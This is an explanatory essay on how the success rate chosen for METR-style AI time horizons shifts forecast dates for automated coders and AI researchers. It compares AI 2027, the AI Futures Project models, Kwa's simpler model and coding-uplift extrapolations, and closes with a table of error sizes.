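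The doubling time can also change during the wait. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10 percent less time than the last. The delay for 80 percent is then 8.7 months instead of 9.3, and the delay for 99 percent on the logistic curve is 22 months instead of 31. With this shortening, the horizons at every success rate become infinite after 40 months, so the choice of success rate affects the forecast date less as that point approaches. Several forecasters expect this kind of growth, which they call superexponential.

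### AI 2027 and the 80% horizon

The best-known forecast built on time horizons, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), described in detail how AI might develop from 2025 onward. Its timelines model extrapolated METR's 80 percent horizon, rather than the 50 percent one, to a "superhuman coder". This is an AI system as productive as an AI company's coding staff would be if every coder matched the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. At the time, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

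The curve published with the scenario put the 80% horizon at about four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon in August was 25 minutes, which some readers took as strong evidence against the forecast. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42 minutes in November, still only a little over a sixth of the year-end forecast.

But the published curve contained an error, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) acknowledge in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The 80% horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central model trajectory that matches the scenario's speed. GPT-5 was therefore only weak evidence against the model, though it was good evidence against the graph.

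Using the wrong success rate would have hidden the shortfall. Comparing Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of nearly five hours with the published curve would have made progress look ahead of schedule.

### What the AI Futures Model requires

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replaced this model in December 2025. Their *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also extrapolates the 80% horizon, but it forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder" that could replace an AI company's whole coding staff. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power, for AI that speeds up AI research, and for doublings of the horizon that get easier as it lengthens.

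With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Most of that delay came from changes to the model, such as a lower estimate of how much current AI speeds up research. Only about 0.6 years came from the 80 percent horizon growing more slowly than expected. The forecasters noted that by looking only at 80 percent, they had left out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50 percent.

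It is much harder to say how long an automated coder's 80 percent horizon must be. Kokotajlo wondered whether one month would be enough or whether it would need to be 100 years. Those lengths differ by a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings. At a four-month doubling time, that is nearly three and a half years of uncertainty, compared with nine months for the choice between 50 and 80 percent.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how much the required time horizon depends on judgment. Kokotajlo cut his median requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential trend with his new doubling time of four months, that cut brings the forecast date for an automated coder forward by six months. Accepting a 50 percent success rate at the one-year horizon would bring it forward by another nine months. His median forecast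 moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because both had also shortened their estimates of the doubling time.

A forecaster who requires a higher success rate on shorter tasks may arrive at the same date as one who accepts a lower success rate on longer tasks. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, agents reach an 80% horizon of one year on the same day as a 50% horizon of five years.

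Agents may not need to complete year-long tasks, because, as Cotra points out, people nearly always break year-long projects into smaller pieces. If agents could do the same, she suggests, an agent that consistently completed 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough could itself be a two-month task. If it did work, agents would not need to complete tasks longer than about two weeks, and the main unknown would be the required success rate, since "consistently" could mean 80 percent or 99 percent.

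Kokotajlo has a different reason. According to a post by one of his co-forecasters at the AI Futures Project, he thinks an automated coder only has to handle tasks long enough to reach "escape velocity", where its horizon grows faster than the length of the tasks it needs to do. The co-forecaster says he doesn't feel he fully understands the argument.

The shape of the trend affects the forecast date even more than the required length does. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, assuming a purely exponential trend moved the forecast for the automated coder five years later, to 2034. Kwa objects that the model is far too sensitive to this choice. He found that changing the parameter for how quickly doublings get easier could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

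### Forecasts without a time horizon

Kwa's response, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026), presents a model that does not use time horizons. The model has eight parameters instead of 33 and tracks the share f of AI research tasks that AI can do. That share follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. People do the remaining tasks, so research labor speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f).

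The 99 percent in the title is the share of tasks automated, not a success rate. The model contains no success rate or task length, though someone still has to decide how reliably AI must do a task before it counts as automated. The choice of percentage matters for the same reason that the choice of success rate matters for time horizons. On a logistic curve, going from 50 to 99 percent automation takes 3.3 times as much growth in the logarithm of effective compute as going from 50 to 80 percent (ln 99/ln 4).

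In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the date moved back most when he assumed that further software improvements get harder to find more quickly, or that automation increases more slowly as models improve. He chose the parameters largely by educated guess and puts little weight on the exact year.

The AI Futures Project has since moved away from time horizons as well. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give two reasons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*: nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree about how superexponential the trend is. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. This measure already accounts for unreliability, because engineers lose time when an agent fails.

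The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates, published by the AI Futures Project, were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the requirement to 32, the full model's median, adds only three and a half months. The required uplift is much less uncertain than a required time horizon that could be one month or 100 years, though estimates of today's uplift rely heavily on self-reports from AI company employees.

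Their latest forecast dates are much earlier. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that an AI company would rather keep than all its human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

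The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They checked the date with several simple extrapolations, such as trends in the share of tasks Anthropic has automated, and most pointed to 2027. None of these extrapolations uses a time horizon, so changing the success rate from 50 to 80 percent would not directly move their dates.

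### How large the other errors are

Measurement error, differences between kinds of work, and uncertainty about the required length also lengthen or shorten a horizon by some factor, so the delay formula converts them into months too.

| Source of error | Factor | Months at a 3.6-month doubling time | Months at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using 50% where a scenario needs 80% | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| Using 50% where it needs 99% | 69 to 410 | 22 to 31 | 43 to 61 |
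| Using software tasks to predict visual computer use | 40 to 100 | 19 to 24 | 37 to 47 |
| Using benchmark tasks to predict everyday work at OpenAI | 33 | 18 | 35 |
| 95% interval for GPT-5, either side | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, upper side | 5.5 | 9 | 17 |
| Requiring 100 years instead of one month | 1,200 | 37 | 72 |

Time horizons differ more between kinds of work than between 50 and 80 percent success rates. In METR's comparison, horizons for visual computer use were growing about as fast as those for software but were roughly two years behind. Growth rates can also differ. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was doubling only about every 20 months, so if its 50 percent horizon were five times its 80 percent horizon, the delay between them would be almost four years.

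METR's comparison used data up to early 2025, and AI agents have become much better at using computers since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. That score can't be converted into a time horizon without knowing how long the tasks take people, so the gap between computer use and software tasks may have narrowed or may just have moved to longer tasks.

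Confidence intervals on individual models' horizons matter less for forecast dates than they seem to, because a trend uses many models and errors in either direction partly cancel. The error from choosing the wrong success rate doesn't cancel, because it shifts the date in the same direction for every model. But the intervals get wider at success rates further from 50%. The interval for GPT-5's 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes, which is three doublings, compared with 2.4 doublings between its central estimates at 50% and 80%.

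Errors from several sources multiply. An early critique of METR's forecast combined the 80 percent requirement with the finding that people who know a project work 5 to 18 times as fast as outsiders. Together these give a factor of 25 to 90, which delays the forecast date by about three to four years at a seven-month doubling time. Others objected that knowing the project helps much less on a month-long task, perhaps by a factor of 2 to 4. The combined delay is then about two to two and a half years, and the success rate accounts for more than half of it.

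Errors can also offset one another. Requiring a 10 percent success rate instead of 50 percent makes the horizon up to 13 times longer, but if the work involves visual computer use, the horizon could be 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A forecaster who used the 50 percent software horizon would then date the scenario too early, even though the scenario needs far less than 50 percent reliability.

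Tests on ordinary work suggest that the kind of work is often a larger obstacle than the gap between 50 and 80 percent success. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI in November. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on a benchmark of freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced work that a paying client would accept on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent when the benchmark came out. Agents are still far from 50 percent on that mix of projects, so getting from 50 to 80 percent is not yet the main obstacle.

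The choice of success rate is most likely to be the largest source of error in a forecast date when a scenario consists of software work of a known length and needs 99 percent reliability, or when a very small chance of success is enough. It may also be the largest source of error for large programming tasks that are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 agents will have a 50 percent horizon of years to decades on such tasks, but a 90 percent horizon of only hours or days. Two working years and two working days, for example, differ by a factor of 250, or eight doublings, which take 29 months at the faster pace. The curve fitted to METR's tasks gives 13 months for the same change from 50 to 90 percent.

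For a scenario that needs about 80 percent reliability, the required task length and the kind of work usually affect the forecast date more than the choice of success rate does. For instance, a forecast of AI-driven research depends heavily on when AI becomes good at choosing research directions, and METR's software tasks provide little evidence about that at any success rate.
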